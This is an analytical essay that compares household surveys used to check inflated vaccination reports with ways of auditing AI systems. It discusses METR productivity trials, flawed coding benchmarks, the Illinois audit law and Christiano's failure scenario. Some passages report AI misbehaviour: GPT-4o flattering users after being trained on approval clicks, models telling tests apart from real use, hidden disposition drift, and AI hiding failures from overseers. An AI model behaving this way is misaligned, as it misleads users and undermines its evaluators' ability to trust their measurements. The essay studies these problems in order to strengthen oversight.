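Governments decide whether to hold a survey and which kind. Publish What You Fund's *Household surveys* (2016) describes DHS, MICS and a World Bank survey of living standards as competing products. Governments choose among them according to the data they need, but cost and available funding also strongly influence the choice.

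| Step | DHS | MICS | What the government controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | USAID until 2025, with other donors | UNICEF, with other donors | Its own contribution, and whether to hold a survey |
| Questionnaire | ICF's standard form | UNICEF's standard form | Optional topics and translation |
| Sample | National agency, with an ICF expert | National agency, with UN support | The list of census areas |
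| Interviews | National agency | National agency | Hiring and daily supervision |
| Results | National agency and ICF | National agency and UNICEF | The data, and so the timing of their release |

According to ICF International's *Survey Organization Manual for Demographic and Health Surveys* (2012), a statistics office is often the best choice to run a DHS because it usually holds the list of census areas, has the most experience of national surveys and has offices around the country. Similarly, the Lao Statistics Bureau ran the 2017 MICS in Laos with the health and education ministries and technical support from the United Nations.

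The manual also allows a health ministry to run a DHS, and counts the ministry's use of the results as an advantage. But under ISS the health ministry also compiled the figures that determined the payments, so a survey it ran itself would have been a poor check on them.

### What protects the results

The standard questionnaire makes it hard for a ministry to reword the vaccination questions in its favour. Countries add their own topics, but they ask the core questions in much the same way, which also lets researchers compare countries.

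ICF's staff provide a second check. They usually make 8 to 14 visits to a country, and the manual's typical plan has 13 visits totalling 32 weeks. A sampling expert comes for two weeks, the country manager spends four weeks on training the interviewers, and one three-week visit is for monitoring the fieldwork. ICF therefore strongly influences how interviewers are supposed to work, but its staff see only some of the interviews.

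The strongest safeguard is probably that anyone can obtain the microdata, the anonymized answers from each household. Lim and colleagues used them to make their own calculations of coverage. To falsify a DHS, a government would have to alter thousands of records and keep them consistent, whereas a ministry can change an administrative figure by editing one total. Short Fabic (2026) reports in *The Current Status of The Demographic and Health Surveys Program* that 5,677 people from 124 countries downloaded DHS data in the first three months of 2026. She works for ICF, so she has an interest in showing that people use the data.

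But microdata contain nothing about a settlement missing from the list of areas, and a carefully invented interview looks like a real one.

### Where a government could interfere

A ministry would find it difficult to falsify the interviews, because it would need the cooperation of teams all over the country. The suspicious MICS results that Cutts and colleagues listed are not evidence that any government falsified interviews.

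A government can challenge a survey result it doesn't like, as Ethiopia did when it ran EPI surveys to check its low DHS results of 2005 and 2011. Ethiopia's doubts were reasonable, but governments have less reason to commission a second survey when the first shows high coverage. Checking only the low results would push the accepted figures upwards.

A government could also delay or withhold results, since the countries own the data. But when Khaki, Molenaar and colleagues collected examples of unpublished surveys in 2025, they found that the surveys had gone unpublished because the donor had stopped paying.

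Laws can restrict what others do with survey figures. In 2018 Tanzania amended its Statistics Act to make it an offence to publish statistics that contradicted official ones. Parliament removed the criminal penalties for independent statistics the next year, after the World Bank and others objected. The 2018 amendment could have deterred a researcher from using survey data to dispute a ministry's coverage figure, though it did not stop the national statistics office from running its own surveys.

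Donors have influence too. The ICF manual says that the countries taking part in DHS were mainly those receiving USAID assistance, so the choice of countries partly followed American aid policy. Gavi and everyone else who used the surveys to check government reports also depended on USAID continuing to pay.

### The cuts of 2025

*When health data go dark* (Khaki, Molenaar and colleagues, 2025) reports that from late January 2025, American staff of the DHS programme could no longer approve new data requests. USAID's support ended in February, according to the DHS Program, and Brookings' *An ode to the Demographic and Health Survey program* (2025) places the termination in the week of 24 February. *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* (Jerving, 2026) reports that the Trump administration cancelled a $236.8 million contract with ICF, due to run from 2024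 to 2029. The cancellation halted more than two dozen surveys. Our World in Data counted 23 affected countries, according to bne IntelliNews' *USAID funding cuts have disrupted crucial Demographic and Health Surveys* (2025).

Khaki and colleagues describe where some of the surveys stood at the end of March 2025.

| Stage | Surveys |
|---|---|
| Interviews finished, full results not released | Malawi, Zimbabwe, Zambia, Nigeria, DR Congo |
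| Interviews under way | Ethiopia; Uganda (malaria survey) |
| Planned for 2025 or 2026 | Philippines; Togo; Nepal (survey of health facilities) |

The Democratic Republic of the Congo had published only a summary of its key findings, and its previous national data were more than ten years old. *Navigating Uncertainty* reports that the cuts also disrupted preparations for the 2027 DHS in Nepal, where USAID had been the main donor.

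ICF used its own money to keep the data archive running. In July 2025 the Gates Foundation gave the programme $39 million over three years. The Population Reference Bureau's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026), a report on a conference session, lists another $4 million from Bloomberg Philanthropies. The Gates grant comes to $13 million a year, just over a quarter of the cancelled contract's $47 million a year. Governments and other donors, such as the World Bank and UNICEF, also pay for individual surveys.

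This money was enough to restart much of the work. By spring 2026 the programme had released data from six surveys in six months, and 15 more were under way. Countries that had never relied on USAID continued without interruption. Others have postponed their surveys or are still looking for money, and Jerving reports that some have not been in touch since USAID's local staff stopped arranging the next survey with them. ICF has also paused the revision of the core questionnaire, a process that normally takes five years and involves specialists around the world.

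The programme now has a different dominant funder, and the Gates grant ends in mid-2028. PRB reports that the foundation has had limited success attracting other donors. Jacob Adetunji of the foundation told the conference that the foundation was giving everyone three years to find a long-term solution, and added, "I don't really know what the result will be." A United Nations task force plans to report on long-term options in March 2027. To protect the existing data, ICF is making sure countries have their own copies and has asked other organizations to host backups of the archive.

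The United States may return as a funder, though perhaps not of the DHS. *The Advancing Global Health Annual Program Statement (AGH/APS) Mechanism*, an analysis by the health policy research organization KFF, reports that between July and September 2026 the State Department invited applications for work on population surveys and disease surveillance. Subtracting the amounts for the other calls from KFF's total leaves about $80 million for this one. As of November 2026 the department had not publicly announced any awards.

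### Fewer surveys behind the estimates

WHO and UNICEF received only 18 national immunization surveys for their July 2026 estimates, compared with 50 in 2024 and an average of 33 a year from 2015 to 2019. Some of the drop may be due to timing, since 2024 was an unusually busy year for surveys. The agencies warned that weaker data systems would lead to preventable outbreaks and deaths, and that their estimates did not yet reflect the full effect of the aid cuts.

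The agencies did not publish the number of countries without a recent survey. Surveying each of the 57 countries that Gavi supports every five years would take 11 or 12 surveys a year, so 18 a year would be enough if they were spread evenly. South Sudan shows that they are not. The agencies estimate that its DTP3 coverage rose from 61% in 2019 to 73% in 2025. In answers to questions from a public webinar, which TechNet-21's *Invitation WUENIC 2025 results webinar* (2026) reproduces, they explained that the last survey there measured coverage in 2016, when it was about 50%, and that the improvement since then is based on the government's reports.

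The agencies can still reject a government's report when there is no survey, but they have less evidence for an estimate of their own. For BCG vaccine in the Gambia, WHO and UNICEF (2026) list surveys for 2015 to 2018, all finding 97% to 99%, and none after that. The government reported 79% for 2024 and 99% for 2025, and the agencies estimated 82% for 2025. A jump of 20 points in a year is easy to notice, but the agencies' rule against sudden changes would not have caught a reported rise of 5 points a year for four years, and there would have been no recent survey to check it against.

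Ethiopia's DHS was in the field when the American money stopped, and its results have since begun to appear. One participant in the webinar pointed out that first-dose coverage seemed largely stalled in the DHS, while the agencies' estimates showed a falling number of children without any vaccine. The agencies replied that surveys of Ethiopia often disagree, and that they would use the DHS once its results were final and revise earlier years if necessary. They are also waiting for a DHS from Kenya.

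The loss of surveys affects estimates of the number of infants as well as the share vaccinated. The agencies take the number of infants from the United Nations, and PRB reports that DHS surveys supplied 24% of the fertility data and 57% of the data on deaths of children under five behind the UN's population figures for the least developed countries. Without new surveys, researchers would find it harder to tell how many children missed their vaccines and whether fewer children were dying.

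Gavi's public and internal messages differ in emphasis. Gavi's *Strong progress in lower-income countries underscores need for sustained investment in immunisation* (2026), published on the same day as the estimates, reported that three-quarters of supported countries had maintained or improved DTP3 coverage, but did not mention the fall in surveys. Two weeks earlier, in *Joint Alliance Update on Country Delivery*, Maphosa, Lemango and O'Brien (2026) had told Gavi's Board that poor data made it hard to correct problems locally in fragile countries, and that these countries needed regular surveys. Their slides showed that in 33 countries, including South Sudan, WHO would have less than half a full-time post for work on data in the years to 2030.

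Lemango, who heads immunization at UNICEF, also told reporters that the ability to track outbreaks had been "considerably impacted", according to Oman Observer's *UN warns of cracks in global immunisation system* (2026). Outbreaks are a useful check on coverage figures because measles spreads where children are unvaccinated, whatever the clinics have reported. A country that loses both its surveys and its outbreak surveillance has little besides clinic reports with which to judge its coverage.

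Better use of those reports can fill part of the gap. Countdown to 2030, a research collaboration, worked with Gavi in 2024 to help 26 African countries analyse their routine clinic data, which are continuous and cover every district. The project checked whether reports were complete and compared them with surveys where it could. The completeness check would miss an invented dose on a complete form, and the comparison requires a survey.

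### What a survey costs

The cancelled contract gives a rough idea of the price of a DHS. The programme had completed over 250 surveys by 2011 and 452 by early 2025, or about 15 a year between those dates and 11 a year since 1984. At $47 million a year, USAID was paying roughly $3 million to $4 million per survey. That figure overstates what USAID paid for the surveys themselves, because the contract also covered the archive, training and other services, but it leaves out what governments and other donors paid.

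At that price, the $140 million that Lim and colleagues thought Gavi had overpaid would pay for 33 to 44 surveys, enough for one in most of the 51 ISS countries. That sum is more than three times the Gates grant that now supports the DHS programme. Even Gavi's estimate of the overpayment, $30 million to $40 million, is about as large as the grant.

Gavi might not have saved money by paying for surveys itself. One survey every five years in each of the 51 countries would have cost about $32 million to $44 million a year. Gavi spent about $48 million a year on ISS up to 2006, and the overpayment was about $23 million a year. Surveys probably cost less then, and one that covered only vaccination would have been cheaper, but full DHS surveys would have been an expensive way to check a scheme of that size.

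The surveys that exposed the over-reporting cost Gavi little because USAID, UNICEF and others were already paying for them, mainly to learn about births, deaths, nutrition and disease. Vaccination questions are a small part of the DHS questionnaire, so they add little to the cost as long as someone pays for the rest.

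## What would a comparable audit of AI systems look like?

AI developers publish figures about their own products, such as scores on standard tests and numbers of users. Customers and governments rely on these figures much as Gavi relied on clinic reports, and usually cannot check them. An auditor of AI systems could copy six features that let the household surveys check the clinics' reports. Gavi's data quality audit also had some of these features.

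| Feature | Data quality audit | Household surveys |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor draws the sample | Yes, of districts | Yes, of households |
| The auditor asks the people the programme is for | No | Yes |
| Nobody taking the measurement gains from a high result | Partly, since ministry staff were on the team | Yes, unless the health ministry ran the survey |
| The auditor repeats the measurement | Mainly after a failure | About every five years |
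| The auditor publishes the data | A report on the country | Anonymized answers, open to anyone |
| The result affects money | Yes, through the 80% pass mark | Not under ISS |

The surveys found over-reporting that the audit missed, even though only the audit affected payments. The biggest difference is that survey interviewers spoke to families. If an auditor can't have all six features, that is probably the one to keep.

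The last feature can also undermine the others, since paying for high survey results would have tempted clinics to falsify vaccination cards. A safer rule would have reduced a payment when reported coverage was far above the survey figure, and paid nothing extra for a high survey figure. A ministry could then have protected its money simply by reporting accurately.

### Three instruments and their counterparts

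| Vaccination | AI | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative reports | Developers' own test scores and usage counts | Whether the figures are true, or matter to users |
| Data quality audit | Outside reviews of logs, test records and safety documents | Whether the records match what happened to people |
| Household survey | Outcomes in a random sample of the people affected | Rare harms, and effects that people can't notice |

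Published studies support parts of this table. METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI systems, asked programmers whether they would accept code that had passed an automated test into the software they were responsible for. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared the amount of code programmers wrote with the amount of software they released. Both studies moved from an easily produced count towards something users care about, as the household surveys did by collecting data in homes instead of clinics. But the parallel with vaccination is an analogy, not a finding of either study, and it is the only support for the table's middle row.

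The analogy is weakest on whether the thing being counted is known to help people. Medical trials had already shown that three doses of DTP vaccine protect a child, so an interviewer only had to find out whether the child had received them. An auditor can't assume that using an AI tool benefits the user, and so has to measure the outcome as well as the use, which is harder.

People also know less about their contact with AI than about their children's vaccinations. A mother usually knows that her child has had an injection, even if she forgets how many, but a job applicant may never learn that software rejected the application, so interviewing the applicant would not reveal it.

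### Felt speed and measured speed

People can also be wrong about whether a tool helped them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR study of 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects. They listed 246 tasks that their projects needed, each taking about two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI tools for each task. They earned $150 an hour regardless of the result.

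The researchers defined the effect of AI as

change in time = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

and estimated it with a regression that allowed for how hard each task had looked beforehand. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed that it had cut it by 20%. In fact tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. For a task that takes two hours without AI, the programmers' impression implies about 1 hour 36 minutes with it, and the measurement about 2 hours 23 minutes.

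The measurement was not fully independent, because the programmers logged their own times. But they logged each task separately and did not choose which ones to do with AI. Most of them also recorded their screens, and the researchers reviewed 29% of the recordings, 143 hours in all. The programmers' logs differed from their own general impression by about 40 percentage points.

An auditor should therefore ask users what happened on a particular occasion rather than how much AI helps them overall. The vaccination surveys had this advantage because they asked mothers about the doses their children received, not what the doses were worth.

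The trial tested tools from the first half of 2025, which developers have since replaced several times. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). The estimate for the original group had gone from a slowdown to a speedup, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI coding tools, describes it as "essentially unchanged". METR's wording, "a speedup of -18%", may have caused the mistake.

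METR does not trust the new figures much either. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers told METR they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks that the coin toss assigned to be done without AI. Others refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour. The missing tasks are probably the ones where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speedup is larger. Vaccination surveys had the opposite bias, overstating coverage because the children they missed were mostly unvaccinated.

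METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When asked in several ways how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave medians of 1.4 to 2 times. METR (2026) acknowledges the survey's weaknesses. It found participants through GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and through academic directories, social media and its staff's contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied.

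Seven participants said on at least two questions that their work was worth at least ten times as much. METR could inspect the finished work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial.

METR recommends that future surveys ask managers or productivity researchers, who are used to judging a whole team's output. That might help inside a company, but a manager who chose to buy the tools has a stake in the answer, much as a district health manager had a stake in the clinics' totals.

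### Code written and software used

A company can count what programmers produce instead of relying on impressions, but the result depends on what it counts. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They compared each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active programmer in the same calendar week one year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that do a task unsupervised.

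| What the researchers counted | Output with AI tools, relative to without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 times |

The same tools raised commits, a measure of coding activity, by 180% and releases by 30%. The researchers also followed four software marketplaces, Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the marketplaces, and more of the new apps failed to find even a small audience.

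Every commit was real, whereas some of the doses that clinics reported were not. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to bottlenecks, because people still have to review and publish the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort. A value below 1 means that a large supply of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 180% to a customer who wants finished software, and an auditor checking the vendor's logs would find nothing wrong.

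The estimates may be biased because the programmers chose when to adopt AI, and some may have done so just as they began a busy project. To reduce this problem, the researchers matched programmers on their previous 12 weeks of activity and, as a test, ran the same analysis on tools without AI. They could not measure code quality directly, and their data leave out most software that companies write for internal use. Some of the data came from Microsoft, which sells one of the tools, so outsiders may find it hard to repeat the whole analysis.

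*Vibe Coding* cites figures from Faros AI, a company that sells software for tracking engineering work, on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more with AI, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output. An auditor who interviewed only the people using the tool would miss the effect on colleagues who check their work, so the sample needs to include both.

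### When users' approval becomes the reward

Asking users is also a poor check if the developer has already trained the system to please them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened with GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI trains its models to give responses that score highly, and for an April 2025 update it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model praised users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

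Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard tests and a trial with a small number of users, and both looked good. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in them. Some of its expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway, then began withdrawing it on 28 April, three days after the rollout was complete.

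A closer counterpart to the household survey would ask people weeks later what they did with a chatbot's advice and how it turned out. Someone the chatbot encouraged to leave a job might click thumbs-up that evening and give a very different answer a month later.

All this comes from OpenAI, which calls its explanation an early assessment. The company changed several things at once, so its account doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the clicks. The account is more credible than most company statements because OpenAI admits to overruling its testers, but nobody outside the company could check it against the training data.

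### Auditing the test itself

Developers often support their claims with benchmarks, standard sets of problems that a computer can mark. One of the best known, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problems taken from real bug reports in 12 open-source projects. The AI system writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether it works.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of the company's models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the problem did not mention, so they rejected correct fixes. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

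Those faults made scores too low, but OpenAI also found an error that made them too high. Every leading model it examined could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions, which means developers had trained the models on material from the test. The two errors can partly cancel, as errors do when a district's clinics report too many doses and its census estimate includes too many infants.

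OpenAI's choice of problems limits what its audit could find. Examining the problems a model fails is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but it misses most tests that are too lenient, because a problem with a lenient test looks solved.

To examine the fixes that had passed, METR recruited four maintainers (the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts) from three of the 12 projects. They reviewed 296 fixes written by AI and 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted in the past, without knowing which were which. They approved only 68% of the human fixes, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. A model with 34% approval would score 50%.

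Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' figures averaged about 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. Some fixes were badly written, and others did not solve the problem or broke other code.

This is the closest of these studies to a household survey, because maintainers have to maintain the code they accept. But METR recruited them by email instead of drawing them at random, and together they covered only 95 of the 500 problems. Each model had a single attempt with no feedback, whereas a human programmer can revise a fix after a reviewer objects. The newest model in the study dates from 2025. METR suspects that better instructions would remove many of the faults, and it presents the gap as a reason not to read scores literally, rather than as a limit on what AI can do.

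OpenAI had advised other developers to move to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited SWE-Bench Pro too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review counted 200 and human engineers counted 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation because of this second audit.

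OpenAI's findings were useful, but the company uses these benchmarks to compare its products with its competitors', so it matters that others check them. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the benchmark itself, now labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

### What auditors have to do by law

Outside evaluators such as METR already have several of the six features. METR observed the people who use the tools, repeated its experiment and published the data from both rounds. But its samples are small or unrepresentative, and no developer's income depends directly on its findings.

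The Illinois law SB 315 makes a different kind of audit compulsory. Starting in 2028, large developers of the most advanced AI models must have an independent audit every year. The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the Act and assesses its internal controls, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety.

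The Illinois law has some good protections. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the auditor can't have any financial interest in the developer beyond the fee, and that the fee can't depend on the result. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents.

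However, the developer hires the auditor. Gavi chose the firms that audited ministries, so a firm that gave a country a failing audit did not have to worry about that country's next contract. An auditor in Illinois who writes a harsh report will still be paid for it but may not be hired the next year.

The audit also mostly examines paperwork. A version of the bill published by the Illinois General Assembly defines a developer's safety framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risks. An auditor can compare the developer's conduct with these documents without speaking to anyone the AI has affected. In this way the Illinois audit resembles the data quality audit, which a clinic could pass if its papers agreed with each other.

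For catastrophic risks, requiring a review of the developer's precautions may be the best that a legislature can do. A survey can't measure a disaster that hasn't happened, and finding no victims would be little evidence about the chance of a disaster next year. The precautions already exist, so an auditor can examine them. But this kind of audit leaves out everyday harms, which a survey could measure.

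Publication is limited too. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the developer must put a "high-level summary" of the audit report on its website within 30 days. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full report could help someone attack the system. But Lim and colleagues could recalculate vaccination coverage because they had each child's record, and nobody could recheck an AI audit's findings that way from a summary.

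California legislators have considered rules for AI auditors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes a bill, as it stood that year, to create an enrolment system for AI auditors and set minimum standards for their work. LegiList's *AB 1405* summarizes further rules on auditors' recent employment ties with the companies they audit, confidentiality and whistleblower protection. Rules like these could make auditors harder to influence, but they don't determine whom auditors must ask for information.

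A related bill, SB 813, would go further and create a state commission to write the standards. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explains that the commission would set minimum requirements and a more demanding level for systems that substantially exceed them. It could also suspend auditors. Such a commission could write a procedure for auditors, as WHO did for Gavi's, and require them to measure outcomes among users. Illinois instead refers auditors to generally accepted standards and best practices, which leaves them more freedom in a field with little practice to draw on.

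### A survey of people who use AI assistants

For everyday uses of AI, a statistics office could run something much closer to a household survey. Suppose a developer reports that its assistant resolves 85% of users' requests, counting every conversation that ends without a complaint as a success. The office could check the claim in five steps.

1. Draw addresses at random from a national list, without using the developer's customer records.
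2. Ask one adult at each address whether they used an AI assistant in the past month for a problem with money, health, work or official paperwork. If they did so more than once, pick one occasion at random.
3. Ask to see the conversation, as interviewers ask to see a vaccination card, and note the product and the date.
4. Call back a month later and ask whether the problem was solved, whether the person needed other help, and whether a wrong answer cost them anything.
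5. Publish the anonymized answers and repeat the survey every year.

Because the developer does not know who is in the sample, it can't give those people better service or train a model on the questions. The month's delay reduces the problem OpenAI had with thumbs-up clicks, since people answer after seeing how the advice worked out.

The sample size follows from the precision that the office wants:

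number of users = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m² × design effect

Here *p* is the share of requests resolved and *m* is the margin of error. The most cautious choice for *p* is 0.5. With a margin of 3 percentage points and a design effect of 1.5, because interviewers would visit several homes in each area, the formula gives about 1,600 users. Suppose one user in five can't be reached for the second interview, 40% of adults have used an assistant for such a problem, and half of the addresses respond. The office would need 10,000 addresses to get 5,000 interviews and find 2,000 users to start with.

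The unit costs below are rough assumptions, not quotations from survey firms.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 5,000 short interviews at $80 | $400,000 |
| 2,000 longer interviews with users, at $50 extra | $100,000 |
| 1,600 follow-up calls at $50 | $80,000 |
| Two experts reading each of 400 conversations, at $100 an hour for an hour each | $80,000 |
| Design, sampling, analysis and publication | $340,000 |
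| **Total** | **$1,000,000** |

If interviews and calls cost three times as much, the total would be about $2.2 million, still less than the $3 million to $4 million that USAID was paying per DHS. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), the state agency that would run the register of AI auditors expected it to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, not counting the audits themselves.

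If 62% of users in the survey said their problem was solved, the margin of error would be about 3 points, and chance could not explain the gap between 62% and 85%. For a product used by a fifth of the sample, the margin would be nearly 7 points, so the survey could expose a large exaggeration but not rank similar products. The survey would also miss a change of less than about 4 points from one year to the next. The half of addresses that did not respond could bias the result in either direction, and the margin of error does not include this bias.

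The survey would not show that the assistant caused the good outcomes, because some users would have solved their problems anyway. Interviewers could ask people who had similar problems but did not use AI the same questions for a rough comparison, at extra cost. But people who choose to use an assistant may differ from those who don't, so a reliable answer would require a randomized trial like METR's.

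The survey would be too small to measure rare harms. When a random sample of *n* people contains no cases of something, the upper limit of the 95% interval for its prevalence is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. If none of the 1,600 users reported a serious injury or loss, the true rate could still be about one in 500, and higher once the design effect is included. Among 10 million users, one in 500 is 20,000 people. Hospital records or an incident reporting system would be better for finding these cases.

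A government that buys AI services could withhold part of its payment when a developer's published figure is far above the survey's. This would penalize overstated figures without rewarding high scores, and developers could avoid the penalty by publishing a lower number. A fee on all large developers could pay for the survey, so that no company would choose its own auditor. The penalty might still fail to change what developers publish. Ethiopia's health ministry kept using its clinic figures from 2014 to 2017, although it lost Gavi's rewards by doing so.

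## Does the case count against the fear that rewarded measures drift from welfare?

A survey of AI users is a good check only while users can still tell when a system has served them badly. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives reasons to think they may gradually lose this ability. He describes two ways AI could go wrong. In one, AI systems seek influence for themselves. The other, which he calls "going out with a whimper", doesn't require any system to seek power, and its early stages look a lot like ISS.

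Christiano's argument starts from the difference between goals that are easy and hard to measure. He contrasts reducing reported crime with preventing crime, and raising reported life satisfaction with helping people live well. Trial and error works for easily measured goals. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error works much less well for helping Bob decide whether to vote for Alice, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Machine learning can try far more strategies than people can, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between what is easy to measure and what people want.

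Christiano thinks that people will notice when a measure goes wrong and improve it or ban the worst abuses, and that this will work "for a while". As the systems become more complex, people can no longer work out the corrections, so they hand that job to AI, which also learns by pursuing something easy to measure. Eventually the many systems pursuing the old measures work against any large attempt at a fix. In his example of law enforcement, citizens report feeling safer because the authorities hide their failures and suppress complaints. He doubts that there will be a single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

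### What the case can test

If Christiano is right, an early and simple scheme like ISS should go wrong in a way that people can still correct. Reports should rise faster than vaccinations, someone should notice, and the payer should change the rules. That is roughly what happened, but people who think such corrections will always work would have expected the same, so the outcome does little to decide between the two views.

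Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that Christiano is right. The reader also thinks that outsiders would catch a scheme like ISS, and the payer would change it, 90% of the time if he is right and 95% of the time if he is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the chance that he is right, given that this happened, is

(0.30 × 0.90) ÷ (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 0.29

The case should move this reader from 30% to 29%. These numbers are invented, but the change will be small whenever the two probabilities are close.

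### Two readings of Gavi's scheme

The best evidence against the fear is that more children were vaccinated. Household surveys showed a gain in both Lim and colleagues' study of the ISS countries and Jaupart and colleagues' study of Gavi's support as a whole. The ISS countries as a whole did not follow the pattern of Christiano's later stages, in which the measure keeps rising while the thing it stood for gets worse.

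The correction also worked without cooperation from the people who had inflated the figures. Gavi chose a new benchmark for rewards within about three months of the study by Lim and colleagues.

However, the reports did drift, and the study came out eight years after Gavi launched the scheme. The 2003 comparison of 45 countries had given a much earlier warning, finding that changes in reports did not track changes in surveys. Gavi's own audit missed much of the problem. The surveys that revealed it existed because other donors wanted them for different reasons, so the discovery was partly luck.

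Gavi also did more to correct the payments than the reports, which still overstated coverage in 2017. The continued over-reporting supports the fear less than it seems to, because governments over-reported before Gavi paid anyone and kept doing so after ISS ended. This pattern suggests that targets and reputation can distort a figure without any payment. Christiano says institutions already face pressures of this kind, and he expects AI to amplify them.

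The case therefore supports the first half of Christiano's argument, that measures drift under pressure, and the pressure did not have to be strong. The case is poor evidence about the second half, that corrections eventually stop working. Christiano expects them to fail because the systems will become more capable than the people correcting them. Health ministries did not become much better at inflating figures between 2000 and 2008, while researchers gained more surveys and better methods for finding the errors.

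### Counting doses and counting good advice

Researchers could correct the vaccination figures because a child has either had a third dose or not. Even so, their surveys sometimes disagreed by more than 20 percentage points.

Some of what AI systems do is just as easy to check, such as whether a refund arrived or a repaired program runs. But Christiano's examples include helping someone find out what is true rather than persuading them, and increasing their knowledge rather than making them feel less uncertain. These are harder to check because an interviewer can't count true beliefs the way they can count doses.

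Safety tests fall between these extremes. Testers can count how often an AI system refuses dangerous requests, but the count may depend on the system's settings. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, gave two small language models extra training on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. He then tested their self-interest, their willingness to accept human control, and their responses to harmful requests. One of the models normally reasons in writing before it answers. With this reasoning switched on, it behaved no worse than a model trained only on correct advice when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, and got worse only at 90%. With the reasoning switched off, it got steadily worse as the harmful share rose.

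A developer that tested only the normal setting could therefore have approved a model whose tendencies had changed a good deal. Kaplan does not think the model was concealing bad intentions, because its reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers. He also caused the change on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in products that people use.

### Who shapes the answers

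Ministries had little influence over what mothers told interviewers, and ISS gave them no reason to seek any.

When testers question an AI system directly, they rely on the system they are testing for the answers. Kaplan points out that a model's description of itself comes from the same parameters that may have changed. AI systems can also often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that all 12 models studied could do this better than chance, and that the newest model from each of three companies did best. Kaplan cites research in which models behaved much the same even when they said they were being tested, but also an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the test.

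Interviewing users avoids that problem but raises another, because an AI system may have influenced what its users believe. Christiano argues this with a hypothetical example, without measurements, of investors whose advisers manipulate them into thinking their money has done some good. OpenAI's trouble with flattery is a mild real example. The programmers in METR's trial misjudged their own speed even though nobody was trying to mislead them.

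This kind of error does the most damage if it grows. Suppose a chatbot solves the problems of 60% of its users this year and next year. This year, one in 20 of the other users wrongly believes that the chatbot solved their problem, so a survey finds 62%. The developer then trains the chatbot to sound more reassuring, and next year one in five of the others believes it. The survey finds 68%, six points higher, although the chatbot still solves the problems of only 60%. Mothers' forgetfulness was less of a problem for measuring changes in coverage because there was no sign that it was getting worse. Kaplan similarly argues that when one AI model judges another, the judge's mistakes largely cancel out if they are the same before and after a change.

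Users' answers to some questions are harder for a system to influence. A user may overrate a chatbot's advice on a tax refund but will usually know whether the refund arrived.

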